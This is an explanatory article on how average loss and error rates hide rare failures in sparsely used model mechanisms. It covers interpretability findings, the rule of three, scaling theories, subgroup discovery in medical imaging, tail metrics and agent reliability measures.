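# How average metrics hide rare failures among a model's many sparsely used mechanisms

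## Average error, rare inputs and sparsely used mechanisms

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training adjusts the network's many numerical parameters to reduce its average loss over a large set of examples. The loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. Developers usually judge the trained network by its average loss on inputs not used in training, or by its error rate, the share of those inputs on which the output is wrong.

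Average error gives every input the same weight. A network seems to consist of many parts that do different jobs on different inputs, and a part that matters on very few inputs can fail completely while barely changing the average.

### Mechanisms, components and features

A mechanism is a piece of computation inside a model that does one identifiable job, such as copying a name from earlier in the text or recognising a rare word. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise nobody could separate it into parts. For example, many neurons, the units that each compute a single number, apply a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron at zero passes nothing on, so it is idle for that input.

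Researchers usually test whether a part of a model matters by ablation, which means removing the part's contribution, or replacing it with something neutral, and seeing how the output changes. Bushnaq and colleagues applied a method based on this test to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its weight matrices (the tables of parameters that transform one layer's numbers into the next) into very simple pieces. They tuned the split so that the output on any input should need as few pieces as possible, and ablating any combination of the others should preserve that output. Combinations matter because two pieces can cancel each other out, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. About 10,000 pieces had any effect. The model used an average of 205 of them, or 2.1%, at each position in the text.

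That count depends on the method, and the split is rough. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training computation. Bushnaq and colleagues also concede in a footnote that one must first accept that mechanisms exist in real networks.

A component is whatever unit a researcher measures as the carrier of a mechanism. Single neurons make poor components because they often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Much research therefore looks for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "mentions a dog", usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers that a layer computes for a given input). Sharkey and colleagues say that the field still lacks a satisfying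 formal definition of "feature".

The leading explanation of the mixed-up neurons is what Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Superposition lets a network hold more features than it has neurons or dimensions by having the features share the same space. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles, and the network can use each of these for a feature.

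To undo the sharing, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its first layer turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, one per feature and most of them zero. Its second layer approximates the original activations by adding up one direction for each nonzero number. The training loss penalises both errors in this reconstruction and a large sum of the numbers, which keeps the list sparse. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is a word or a fragment of one. That is less than about 0.03% of the features in even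 the smallest dictionary.

Rare concepts are the last to get features in such a dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

Researchers also study circuits, which are groups of a model's components said to carry out a particular task. Bushnaq and colleagues traced circuits for choosing a gendered possessive pronoun and for closing brackets. Ablation is the standard check here too. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", which the model leans towards completing with "sad". When they set each active feature to zero in turn, a feature for wanting to be alone and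 a feature for sadness had the largest effects on that answer.

### Frequency times conditional error

Two quantities describe how a component relates to the average. Its activation frequency is the share of inputs on which it is active. Its conditional error is the error rate or loss on those inputs alone.

Suppose for now that every input uses exactly one mechanism. Take N test inputs and sort them into piles, one pile for each mechanism. The total loss is the sum, over piles, of the number of inputs in the pile times the average loss in it. Dividing by N turns each pile's size into an activation frequency, so with k mechanisms

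L = f₁L₁ + f₂L₂ + … + fₖLₖ

where L is the average loss, f₁ is the activation frequency of mechanism 1 and L₁ is its conditional loss. This is bookkeeping. It holds for any network, good or bad, so long as the piles do not overlap.

No term in the sum is negative, so no mechanism's conditional loss can exceed L divided by its activation frequency. If a model's average error is 2%, a mechanism active on half of all inputs can be wrong at most 4% of the time when it is active, and one active on a tenth of inputs at most 20%. For a mechanism active on 2% of inputs or fewer, the ceiling reaches 100%, so the average doesn't limit its error rate at all. The working components in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model had a mean activation frequency of 2.1%, and most of the features in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries must activate far less often than that.

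### One input in a million

A mechanism that acts on one input in a million and fails every time contributes 0.000001 × 1 to the sum, which adds 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate. If everything else in the model produces an error rate of 2%, the broken mechanism raises it to 2.0001%. Nobody would notice this increase, because on a test of 100,000 inputs, random sampling alone typically moves a 2% error rate by about 0.04 points, some 400 times as much.

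The test probably contains no case of the failure. A random input misses the mechanism with probability 0.999999, so 100,000 random inputs all miss it with probability 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%.

If the model is released and used a billion times a day, the mechanism fails 1,000 times a day. Use on this scale is realistic, since users of the chatbot ChatGPT sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University. Test sets are far smaller, typically hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Whether 1,000 failures a day matter depends on whether the model is misspelling surnames or getting drug doses wrong.

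If n random tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. When the true failure rate is p, the chance of n random tests without a failure is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications as though the risk were zero.

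A run of 100,000 tests with no failures puts the failure rate below about 3 in 100,000. At a billion uses a day, that still allows about 30,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests with no failures, and one in a billion takes three billion, a limit on testing that reliability engineers know well.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the inputs the model will receive in use, which most test sets are not. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI came closer than most in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They sampled real ChatGPT conversations uniformly and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Their study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Before looking at the results for one of those releases, they set the rate at which they expected to detect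 a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. That equals the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 clean conversations and is thirty times the failure rate in the example. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional stress tests crucial for tail risks.

The same arithmetic applies to components. Templeton and colleagues classed a dictionary feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and 65% of the features in their largest dictionary were dead. A feature that is never active in such a sample could still have an activation frequency of up to about 3 in 10 million (roughly, since neighbouring tokens are not independent). Some of the dead features may therefore just be rare. However, Templeton and colleagues expect that better training could reduce the number of dead features, which suggests that faults in the dictionary are at least part of the cause.

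### Many mechanisms at once

Real inputs use more than one mechanism each. If 205 mechanisms are active at every position, summing frequency times conditional loss over all mechanisms counts each error 205 times. The total is then 205 times the average loss, so the identity is only a guide. The ceiling on conditional loss still holds, because the total loss on some of the inputs can never exceed the total loss on all of them. But it is harder to identify which mechanism caused an error. A sound mechanism can have a very high conditional loss because it tends to be active alongside a broken one, and distinguishing the two requires an intervention such as ablation.

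Sorting the inputs by the full combination of mechanisms each one uses makes the identity exact again. Elhage and colleagues do something similar for small networks with more features than neurons. They write the loss as a sum over the number of features active at once, weighting each term by the probability of that number. As features become rarer, the terms for zero and one active feature dominate, and combinations of features contribute little to the loss.

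Superposition causes errors when features are active together. Interference is the error that one active feature causes in another because they share neurons or have overlapping directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are active at strength 1, a reading along the first one's direction gives 1.31, with the extra 0.31 coming from its neighbour.

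A mild error like this may do no harm, but interference can also erase features completely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which a network stores two on-or-off features in a single number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. A positive number means the first is present, a negative number means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme is exact unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the network reads both as absent. If each feature appears independently with probability p, this happens on a fraction p² of inputs.

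If p is one in a thousand, both features appear together on one input in a million, and the reading fails on every such input. By the measure that Shi and colleagues use, it still captures 99.9% of the variation in each feature. The scheme also has a much lower average error than the alternative they compare it with, which stores one feature perfectly and always reads the other as absent. At this value of p, the alternative has 500 times the total squared error. Even among inputs where a given feature appears, the scheme's error rate is only one in a thousand. The 100% failure rate is visible only when inputs containing both features are checked separately.

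*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. But a feature can be both rare and safety-critical, and an average over inputs gives it little weight, however critical it is, unless someone upweights the inputs where it occurs.

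### The average, the tail and every input

Claims that a model "works" conflate three targets. The first is low average error over some distribution of inputs. The second is low error in the tail, the small share of inputs with the greatest error. The third and strictest is low error on every input in a stated set, however rarely it occurs. Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition requires only that a network's features be recoverable on average, and they note that exact recovery on every possible input is a different condition.

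The one-in-a-million mechanism shows how much the targets differ. If the model fails every time it needs this mechanism and is otherwise perfect, its average error is 0.0001%. Its error is 0.01% over the worst 1% of inputs, which still looks excellent, and 100% over the worst millionth. So a tail measure can also miss the failure if the tail includes too many inputs. The claim that the model is correct on every input is false.

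Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same query can succeed once and fail the next time. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query a probability of producing the bad behaviour. They distinguish the highest such probability in a batch of queries from the chance that the batch produces at least one bad output. The two can differ greatly. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad output, the highest probability for any query is only 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one bad output is about 63%.

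People agree on this arithmetic but draw four different conclusions from it. Some still trust the average, some want to measure subgroups and tails of the inputs, some want to measure each internal component, and some want to follow reliability engineering, which has dealt with rare failures in other machines for decades. They disagree about whether optimising average error leaves rare mechanisms broken, whether an explanation of a network that fits on average also holds on every input, whether anyone can estimate failures too rare to sample, and what a guarantee for every component would require.

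## The case for judging a model by its average

If every failure does the same harm, the expected harm from a fault is the number of inputs that trigger it times the harm per failure, so a developer with limited time should start with the most common faults. Suppose one fault spoils 1% of a model's answers and another spoils one in a million. Fixing the first prevents 10,000 bad answers in every million, and fixing the second prevents one. Unless the common fault is 10,000 times as hard to fix, the developer should fix it first. Across all faults, the expected harm per use is the average error rate times the harm per failure, so anything that lowers the average lowers the harm.

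Averages are also easy to measure, because one test set is enough and nobody has to label subgroups or look inside the model. They are stable because every test input contributes to them. If the error rate is 2%, the sampling error is 0.04 points on 100,000 inputs, but about 1.4 points in a subgroup that makes up one input in a thousand, because the subgroup has only 100 inputs.

It is also hard to choose an average selectively, since each test set has only one. A researcher who checks 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding a problem in a model that has none, if the checks are independent. A developer can do the reverse and publish only the subgroups that look good. (Developers can still choose a flattering test set, so the protection is partial.)

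### Falling loss as a count of skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) also give a theoretical argument that a low average loss requires rare skills as well as common ones. They wanted to explain scaling laws, the regular way in which average loss falls as networks grow or train on more data. They assume that prediction breaks down into separate skills, which they call quanta, that a network has either learned a skill or not, and that networks learn the most useful skills first. They also assume that the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, in which the k-th most common skill helps on a share of inputs pₖ proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

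Suppose each input relies on one skill, and the loss on that input is b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

This is the earlier sum of frequency times conditional loss, with only two possible values for the conditional loss. The sum in brackets is the total frequency of the missing skills, and it shrinks roughly as n^−α.

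For Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, this is also the value of α. A network with ten times as many skills would then have only about 17% less reducible loss (the part above a), and its rarest skill would be about a twelfth as frequent. On this theory, a small drop in average loss means that the network has learned many rare skills. But every network still completely lacks the skills beyond its cut-off.

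The amount of training data also limits which rare skills a network can learn. If a network needs 100 examples to learn a skill that one text in a million uses, it needs about 100 million texts. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to training runs that repeat the same texts, and notes that repetition creates no new rare skills.

Michaud and colleagues showed that the theory can work in a toy setting. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

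The evidence from real language was weaker. Most tokens improved at several model sizes, which fits the theory only if several skills contribute to each token. As a rough way to find skills, Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly training on them would change the model's parameters. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

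### Later tests of the theory

Later work supports a regular learning order but suggests that frequency is only one of its causes. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 odd-or-even tasks of equal difficulty. The rank correlation between a task's frequency and when the network learned it was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the tasks exactly in order from most to least frequent, as the theory predicts.

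They then derived a more general rule, in which the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given the skills already learned, divided by its frequency. In one experiment, some tasks built on simpler ones. The network learned the simpler tasks first when both kinds were about equally common, but when the dependent tasks were five times as common, it learned most of those first, apparently by a more direct route.

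Minniti and colleagues also trained networks to write numbers out in words, using only 300 examples. One network got 84.9% of a broad test set right but only 61.7% of numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, which the training examples barely covered. The researchers have not yet tested the theory on ordinary text.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied real language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tracked when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, or translating it and then reversing its letters. The tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of the 76 cases where a task combined simpler ones, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. This fits a hierarchy of skills better than a list of independent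 ones. The study did not measure how often each skill came up in the training text, so it doesn't test the link with frequency.

That link may also depend on the training method. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, argues that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting parameters in proportion to the error signal.

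A rival theory explains how loss can fall without the model learning new skills. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained small networks to compress up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions. When they discouraged superposition, the networks stored the most frequent features and dropped the rest, and the loss matched the total frequency of the dropped features. This is much like the quantization model. When they encouraged superposition, the networks stored all the features in overlapping directions, and the loss fell in proportion to one over the number of dimensions, for a wide range of feature frequencies. The loss fell this way because the squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m.

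Four families of open language models fit the second pattern, so their falling loss might reflect less interference among features they already had. Shi and colleagues caution that the evidence concerns the models' output layer and does not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A falling average loss is decent evidence that a model has improved on many things, but nobody can currently tell from it which rare skills the model has.

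### How much weight log loss gives the tail

The usual training loss for language models gives bad failures some extra weight. The loss on each token is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in a billion, the loss on that token is 20.7 nats. If this happens on one token in a million, it adds about 0.00002 nats to an average that is typically 2 to 3 nats per token.

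The fault's share of the total loss is about eight times its share of the tokens, so the average loss gives it more weight than an error rate would. That share is still far too small to notice. To raise the average by even 0.01 nats, the fault would have to add 10,000 nats each time it occurred, which means a probability of e^−10,000 for the correct token.

Most of the loss comes from moderately hard tokens. Michaud and colleagues found that losses near zero were by far the most common in Pythia models but contributed little to the average. The largest contribution came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, which the model had given a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

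### Accuracy on the line

Defenders of the average also have evidence that it predicts performance in new settings. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on data like its training data and on data from a different source, such as newly collected photographs. Accuracy usually dropped in the new setting, but by a predictable amount. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the models lay close to a straight line. Models with better averages in the first setting nearly always had better averages in the second.

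Across 1,060 models trained on a standard set of small photographs, a linear fit between accuracy on the original test and accuracy on a new version had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect line. For satellite images, the R² was 0.984 between average accuracy on the original test and accuracy on images from later years in the worst-performing region of the world. The average therefore also predicted a worst-group score.

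The pattern had exceptions. For wildlife photographs, R² was only 0.54 among models trained from scratch. On slides of possible breast cancer tissue, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate at a new one. But where the pattern holds, developers can pick the model with the best average and expect it to do relatively well elsewhere, without knowing in advance what will change.

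### The reply from MIT

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that the line can result from pooling unlike cases. They worry about spurious correlations, cues that help in the first setting and mislead in the second. For instance, a model might learn to recognise a disease by a marking that only one hospital prints on its X-rays.

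For their main case, they trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to detect any abnormality. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out X-rays from those collections, then ran it on 71,433 X-rays from another institution and recorded which ones it got right. Over all the new X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.85, so models that were more accurate on the original collections tended to be more accurate on the new X-rays too.

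They then searched for X-rays on which this order reversed. Their method, OODSelect, looks for the set of images, of a chosen size, with the lowest correlation across models between accuracy in the first setting and accuracy on the set. Because there are far too many possible sets to try each one, OODSelect gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step, with a penalty for straying from the chosen size. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among the results, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations.

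On a chosen set of 30,000 X-rays, the correlation was −0.99. It was still −0.46 on a set of 55,000, or 77% of the total, and vanished at about 60,000. Random sets of 30,000 gave 0.85, and the 30,000 images that models most often got wrong gave 0.26, so difficult images alone do not explain the reversal. The same search found reversed subsets in other datasets, though some were small:

| Task | Examples in the new setting | Models trained | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower |
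|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities in chest X-rays | 71,433 | 1,800 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 710 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 944 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 4,200 | 30% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 944 | 27% |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 2,980 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 2,804 | 6% |

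*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, MIT EECS's announcement of the work, reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. The correlations alone cannot establish this, because a correlation of −0.46 is a trend across many models, with plenty of exceptions, and does not show that the best model came last. The 75% figure also does not mean that the best model misdiagnosed 75% of patients.

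The search also picked the X-rays because they reversed the order. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the selection on new models but not on new patients, so the selection gives a hospital no simple rule for recognising the patients at risk. They did find that models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area. Medical imaging researchers call such concealed subgroup failures hidden stratification.

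One group of models, general vision-language models tested without further training, did not show the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues found that these models' accuracy on the chosen subsets still rose with accuracy in the first setting, with a correlation of 0.94 for chest X-rays. They don't regard this as proof of robustness, because both settings may have been equally new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

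A defender of averages can accept all of this and still point out that, over the full set of 71,433 X-rays, the models with better averages tended to make fewer mistakes, so a hospital that chose one of them would probably misread fewer X-rays in total. Salaudeen and colleagues mention the related view that a correlation that holds in aggregate is not spurious, and reply that it can still harm the patients in the subset. They write in the published abstract that the overall line "can be an artifact" of pooling, where an earlier version had "is often". Whether fewer mistakes overall justify harm to patients in the subset depends on how serious the mistakes are and who is affected by them.

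### When the argument fails

The case for judging a model by its average holds only if failures are about equally serious, the model is used on inputs like those in the test, and nobody is deliberately looking for failures.

Failures can easily differ enough in harm to reverse the priorities. Suppose the common fault from the start of this section misspells a surname, with a harm of 1, and the rare one gets a drug dose fatally wrong, with a harm of 1,000,000. In a million uses, the common fault causes 10,000 failures, for a total harm of 10,000. The rare fault causes one failure, which does 100 times as much harm as all of those combined. The rare fault becomes the priority once one of its failures does more than 10,000 times as much harm as one of the common fault's.

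The obvious fix is to weight each error by the harm it causes. This keeps the principle of minimising expected harm, but the new average takes more testing to estimate and is unstable. The rare fault causes an average harm of 1 per use. A random test of 100,000 inputs will probably miss it, giving an estimate of zero. If the test catches it, the estimate will be at least 10.

The second condition fails when a model meets a different mix of inputs. Miller and colleagues note that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. The earlier model has a 2% error rate and a broken mechanism that one test input in a million needs. In a specialist clinic where one input in ten needs it, the same model's error rate is nearly 12%. Accuracy on the line is reassuring about many natural changes of setting, but it concerns how models rank against each other,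 and the best of them may still be unsafe.

Adversaries violate the third condition, and they can also push a classifier off the line. Miller and colleagues proved that a simple kind of classifier stays close to the line when the data shift in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on, so the shift does little damage. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose the damaging direction instead. Interpretability researchers also disagree about how far to plan for adversaries. One view is that perfect agreement between a network and its explanation under adversarial ablation is not even desirable.

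Someone who sends a million random inputs to a deployed model with a one-in-a-million fault has a 63% chance of hitting the fault. Once they know what triggers it, they can make the model fail every time.

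## The case for measuring subgroups and the worst inputs

Developers can look for the rare failures that averages hide without examining the model's internals. This approach assumes that the problem comes from lumping all the test inputs together. Developers can instead divide the inputs into groups, look separately at the worst inputs, or run each input several times. These methods require only inputs, outputs and correct answers, so outsiders can use them on a model whose parameters are secret. The main difficulties are knowing which groups to examine and telling whether a group's poor results reflect a real weakness or chance.

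### Hidden stratification

An untreated collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can kill a patient. Doctors usually treat it with a drain through the chest wall. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a well-known network for finding the condition on X-rays. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one, apparently because the network had learned to detect the drain. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated.

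Hidden stratification occurs when a labelled class, such as "pneumothorax", contains unlabelled subsets on which a model may do much worse. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, and they describe three ways to find such subsets.

In schema completion, an expert lists the subsets in advance and labels the test data accordingly. A radiologist did this for a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. The detector caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, though the second figure is based on about four misses among just 38 subtle fractures. Schema completion can reveal failures only in the subsets the expert thinks of, and a new treatment that shows up on X-rays can make the list out of date.

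In error auditing, a radiologist looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This is how the problem of missing chest drains was discovered. Auditing takes less work than labelling everything, but the radiologist has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subset may produce too few mistakes to form one.

The remaining approach is to use an algorithm to find candidate subsets. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped X-rays of a given class into clusters with similar activations in the network's last layer, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Among the pneumothorax cases, 84% of the low-error cluster had drains, against 17% of the high-error cluster, so a person looking at the two would probably have noticed the difference. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. X-rays showing metal hardware were unusually easy for the detector, yet they made up 29% of one cluster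 and 26% of the other.

There is a reason to expect clustering to work at least sometimes. As Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) argue in *No Subclass Left Behind*, a network computes its answer from its last-layer activations. If two subsets of a class had identical activations, the network would perform identically on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the activations differ, and the larger the gap, the easier the subsets should be to separate. (This does involve a glance inside the model. Later methods get by without one.)

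### Finding the groups automatically

Hospitals usually break down accuracy by whatever they have on record, such as age and sex, but often even those records are missing. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a way to find groups without such records, using a simplified version of an existing method called DOMINO.

1. Train the classifier as usual, and set aside a validation set and a test set.
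2. Run every validation image through a separate, general-purpose image model, which turns it into a list of numbers describing its content. Compress the list.
3. Attach the classifier's own prediction for that image, such as a 90% probability of disease.
4. Fit 15 overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the results, so that images in one cluster look alike and get similar predictions. A setting called γ controls how much the predictions count relative to the content.
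5. Assign each test image to its most likely cluster, and only then use the correct answers to compute the accuracy in each.

Bissoto and colleagues first tested the method on chest X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Both marks usually appeared with disease in the training data, so the classifier learned to rely on them. An analyst who knew only about the lines would have missed the larger gaps that the tags caused. The method was given no information about either mark and still found groups with the right accuracies.

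When the task was to detect an enlarged heart in unaltered X-rays, the method repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were at around 90%. Dividing patients by recorded traits revealed no group with accuracy that low. In photographs of skin lesions, the method found a group of 738 with 5% accuracy.

That last figure is less serious than it sounds, because nearly all the errors were false alarms. Only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so to be wrong 95% of the time the classifier must have called at least 680 harmless lesions malignant. False alarms lead to biopsies and worry, but a missed melanoma would be worse. The method also groups images partly by the classifier's prediction. When a disease is rare, many of the images a classifier calls diseased will be false alarms, so a group made up of those images will almost automatically have low accuracy.

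The same problem affects the larger study that followed, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). On 22,281 test X-rays, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by patient records and image details. In the worst group, the classifier called nearly everyone ill, but only 61% were. It caught 98% of enlarged hearts and cleared only 2% of normal ones. No recorded trait explained what these patients had in common.

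Other groups were easier to explain. One with 76% accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers, which suggests that the classifier treats a pacemaker as a sign of an enlarged heart. In another, which had a disproportionate number of men with a high body mass index, the classifier detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts. Bissoto and colleagues recommend sending patients in such groups to a specialist instead of relying on the classifier, and point out that a hospital can do this even for groups that nobody can explain.

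### Worst-group error, percentiles and conditional value at risk

Worst-group error is the highest average error in any group of test inputs. A high percentile of the loss does not require groups. The 90th percentile, for instance, is the loss that 90% of inputs do not exceed. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean loss over the worst fraction of inputs, such as the worst 10%.

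Suppose a model has the following losses on 20 test inputs, five from each of four groups.

| Group | Losses | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 5.0 | 1.1 |
| D | 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 | 1.5 |

The losses add up to 15, so the average loss is 0.75. The worst group is D, with 1.5. The 90th percentile is 1.6, the 18th of the 20 losses when sorted from smallest to largest. The worst 10% of inputs are the two with losses of 5.0 and 1.8, so the conditional value at risk at 10% is their average, 3.4.

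These measures respond to different faults. Worst-group loss picks out D, where the model is mediocre on everything. Conditional value at risk mostly reflects the single loss of 5.0 in C. The 90th percentile doesn't reflect that loss, because it doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are. If the 5.0 were 50, the percentile would still be 1.6, but the conditional value at risk would be 25.9.

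Worst-group loss depends on how the inputs are divided into groups. It equals the average, 0.75, if all 20 inputs are in one group, and the maximum, 5.0, if each input is its own group. Conditional value at risk, here the mean loss on the worst 10% of test inputs, doesn't require choosing groups. No group that makes up at least 10% of the test inputs can have a higher mean loss than this, including groups no one has thought of.

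The guarantee is of little use when answers are simply right or wrong. The error rate over the worst 10% of inputs is then ten times the average error rate, capped at 100%. The average already gave this upper limit on conditional error. Tail measures add information only when some failures count as worse than others.

### Training for the worst group

Developers can also train a model to do well on these measures. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, usually by giving more weight to whichever groups currently have high loss.

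Training a large network to minimise its loss on the worst group fails when done naively. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) explains that a large network can fit its training examples perfectly. Its training loss is then near zero in every group, so there is nothing left to improve, and the gap between groups appears only on new inputs. Sagawa and Hashimoto had to discourage such a close fit, either by penalising large parameters more than usual or by stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

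Group DRO requires group labels. Sohoni and colleagues replaced the true groups with clusters of last-layer activations and reduced the error on the worst subset by 22% on average over four image datasets, less than half the 51% reduction from training with the true groups. Bissoto and colleagues tried something similar with their pacemaker group. Accuracy on patients with pacemakers, averaged over the healthy and the ill, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but they tested this on only 200 labelled X-rays, so a change of that size could easily be chance.

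### Running the same task again

A language model's results on the same task can vary between runs, and running each task only once also hides this variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical agents, which are models that take actions such as browsing the web or issuing refunds. Both succeed 60% of the time, but one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task. A company can work around the first agent's failures by routing those tasks to people, but it can't work around the second agent's failures.

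From aviation, nuclear power and similar industries they took four dimensions of reliability, and they measured them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome; use the same mix of actions; take them in the same order; cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail; when data formats change; when the user rephrases the request |
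| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures; a combined score for both |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its rules; how mild the violations are |

An agent that succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task scores (2p − 1)² for outcome consistency on that task. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes in five score 0.36, and an even split scores 0. An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because averaging it in would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

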